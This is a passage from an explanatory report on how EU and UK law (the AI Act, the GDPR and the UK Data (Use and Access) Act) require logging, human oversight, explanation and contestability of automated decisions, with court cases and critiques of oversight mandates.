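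Six months may be too short a time to keep logs for appeals. Marie Noon waited about five months from application to approval, and Idaho's dispute over Medicaid budgets has lasted more than 14 years. An agency whose appeals often take a year should therefore keep its logs longer than the minimum. Article 12 covers what the system does but not what people report about it, so an agency could comply fully and still have no record of complaints.

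**Human oversight.** Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

*ComplianceAtlas* treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as three separate abilities, and checks whether overseers can use each in time. For example, a reviewer may be able to block a refusal before the letter goes out but not undo it afterwards. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control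 and asylum.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This addresses some of the problems that a better interface can't fix, but the Act doesn't define how much time or training is enough. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. In the experiment on warnings about AI errors, people who had been warned and people who hadn't gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

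Deployers can also lack information about the system. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of hiring software. They considered software built on another company's general-purpose AI model. The software's provider must comply with the Act, but it may not get the technical details it needs from the model's developer. The employer then struggles to oversee the system because its supplier doesn't fully understand it.

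Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, including data from deployers. User reports and appeals are obvious sources, but the article doesn't require a provider to have a complaint form.

Deployers must monitor the system too. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, Article 26 requires them to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty applies even if they haven't found the cause, so a few credible complaints could trigger it, but only if they reach someone who can order the suspension.

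Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of Annex III system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a sensible aim, but Article 86 doesn't itself give people a right to appeal or to see the underlying evidence. People can complain to a regulator about breaches of the Act, and consumer organisations can bring collective actions, but neither is a quick way to get a single wrong refusal reversed.

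### When the duties apply

The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It postponed the three sections of the Act that contain Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

| Duty | Annex III systems, such as benefits or hiring | Annex I systems, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and log retention (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
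| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | 2 August 2026, on the wording | 2 August 2026, on the wording |
| Explanation of decisions (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, on the wording | Not covered |

Articles 72 and 86 are not in the postponed sections. A&O Shearman's law firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) both give 2 August 2026 as the date for provisions without a date of their own.

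The two articles probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Both apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. On a literal reading, this exempts nearly every system in use today. The Commission's guidance on monitoring isn't due until September 2027.

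The exemption could last a long time because, according to a recital in the amending regulation, it covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold. If a company first sold a hiring tool in November 2027, it could still sell it in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

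Providers and deployers must already take steps to help their staff, including reviewers, understand AI, but since the amendment they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For now, an employer can meet this duty with training that leaves some reviewers unable to spot the system's mistakes.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR already protects people from some automated decisions, whether or not the software counts as high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point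 of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection regulators said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture to take a decision outside the article. Otherwise, any company could avoid the rule by having an employee click once to approve each decision. In the regulators' view, the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

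The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated credit scores, and lenders decided whether to grant loans. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 can still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision, since an officer who nearly always follows the score adds little to it.

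In 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, but showing them how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

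### The Uber drivers

A court case in the Netherlands tested what counts as human involvement in a decision. Drivers in the UK and Portugal sued Uber there, where the company has its European headquarters, for closing their accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers argued that the decisions were automated. Uber replied that employees in its risk team had investigated each case, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account.

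In 2021 Amsterdam's district court accepted Uber's account. The city's court of appeal overturned that ruling in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown its staff's role was more than largely symbolic, and ordered the company to explain the automated decisions to the drivers. Later that year, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying fully.

The two courts applied the same law to the same review process and differed mainly in how much proof they required. An organisation that relies on human review therefore needs records of what its reviewers did. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on Futurium, a forum hosted by the European Commission, similarly asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI, what the clinician had seen and which version of the model had made the recommendation. Seeded cases would be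 even better evidence. If Uber had mixed false fraud alerts with real ones and its staff had rejected most of the false ones, it could have shown that its staff influenced the outcome.

### The UK rules since February 2026

On 5 February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations can now automate significant decisions in most cases without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

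In return, the organisation must give people information about the automated decisions it has made about them, and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest those decisions. A benefits agency that sent a clear refusal letter but gave no way to reach a person would provide only the first of these four safeguards.

The UK law also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated assessment of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. This could give organisations more certainty, but ministers could also require too little involvement.

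Another part of the Act, in force since June 2026, requires organisations to make it easy to complain about how they use personal data, for example through an online form. They must acknowledge each complaint within 30 days and tell the person the outcome. This should help people who were refused something because of wrong data about them, though it doesn't cover every bad answer from a chatbot.

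In both the EU and the UK, adding a genuine reviewer can take away the right to contest a decision under these rules, because that right applies only when the decision is solely automated. HMRC, for instance, maintains that its staff decided each child benefit suspension. If their involvement was meaningful, the parents would have to rely on other appeal rights. This exemption makes some sense if the reviewer is good, but reviewers in experiments missed many errors, and a reviewer can't consider facts that aren't in the file, such as a cancelled flight.

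Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap in the EU, because it covers decisions that people make based on an AI's output. An opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may still have limited effect, since it applies only to high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR's right to an explanation.

### Which designs meet which duties

| Duty | Designs that help | What else the organisation needs |
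|---|---|---|
| Record events and keep logs (AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Log | Software that records events automatically, because manual notes or samples aren't enough |
| Enable human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Reviewer with power to override | Training, support, information about the system's limits and a way to stop it |
| Monitor after release (Articles 26 and 72) | User form, appeal route and log | Staff who analyse the data and can suspend the system |
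| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Log and appeal route | A clear explanation, including for people who haven't appealed |
| Allow people to contest automated decisions (GDPR and UK rules) | Appeal route and reviewer with power to override | In the UK, information about the decision as well |

A good log may be enough for the logging duties, but none of the four designs can meet the other duties alone. A user form does the least by itself, since it lets users report a fault to the provider but gives nobody the power to correct it. An appeal without an independent reviewer may only produce the same decision again. Giving a reviewer an override button but no training doesn't satisfy Article 26, and a review that leaves no record may be hard to defend in court, as it was for Uber.

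The Digital Services Act separately requires platforms to provide an internal appeal route for moderation decisions. A company that runs both a social network and a hiring tool therefore can't assume that one complaints system will satisfy the law for both.

None of these duties specifically requires random audit samples, although Article 72 comes closest to doing so. An organisation could therefore meet them all without learning its system's error rate.

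### Whether mandatory oversight protects people

Critics argue that laws requiring human oversight rest on an unrealistic idea of what people can do. The EDPS lists several mistaken assumptions behind such oversight, about the technology, how people interact with it, and how operators behave. The table shows the first two kinds, with the EDPS's examples.

| Mistaken assumption | Example of what went wrong |
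|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions, including heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence people's judgement | The accuracy of 27 radiologists reading mammograms fell when an AI made wrong suggestions, whatever their experience |
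| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham frequently followed a tool's assessment of suspects |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | Ofqual's advisory group couldn't change how it used its grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the plane's nose down, which contributed to two fatal crashes |

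The EDPS picked these examples to illustrate its points, so they don't show how often oversight fails. But experiments described earlier support several of those points. In the heart sound trial, for example, physicians with a working AI were less accurate than the AI alone.

The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were making the decisions itself when staff rely heavily on its suggestions. It also recommends that systems alert a person when a case doesn't fit, such as when an applicant's declared income conflicts with official records. That could help someone like Noon, but only if the software had the conflicting information.

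The legal scholar Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining 41 policies, he concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. Worse, the policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a person is supposedly checking it. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

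Oversight can also shift blame onto the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human. A log that names the reviewer can make them look responsible for every missed error, even if they had only 15 seconds per case and can't fairly be blamed.

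The AI Act gives reviewers some protection from unfair blame, because it places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on the reviewers themselves. The EDPS also warns against using a human to deflect accountability. But neither stops an employer from disciplining a reviewer for a mistake that the workload made likely. Records of how many cases each reviewer had to handle, and what the screen showed them, would make it harder to blame the wrong person.

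Another view is that oversight depends mostly on the relations among the people around a system, and less on any one reviewer. A reviewer needs managers who accept overrides, a provider who discloses known faults, and a way for affected people to reach someone. The hiring software that Punzi and colleagues examined supports this view, since the employer's oversight depends on information from two other companies. The tutors at Saarland University also needed a lecturer to act on their comments. This view seems right, but regulators may find it harder to inspect relations than to check whether a named person has an override button. If everyone shares responsibility, each organisation may also try to pass it to the next.

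Despite these problems, there is a good case for keeping the mandate. The Uber drivers won because the law required real human involvement and the company couldn't prove there had been any. Human checks can correct errors on a large scale, as HMRC's payroll check did, but without a legal duty an organisation can drop them. Removing the mandate would leave the faulty systems in place and might make them cheaper to run.

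Green's criticism is strongest against laws that only require a person to be present. Duolingo's reviewers rejected far more fake alerts after the company changed their instructions, so the quality of oversight can depend heavily on how an organisation sets it up. Regulators should therefore ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors, such as results from seeded cases, and restrict systems that people can't oversee well. Article 14 gives regulators some basis for this because it requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but they can't use it until December 2027.
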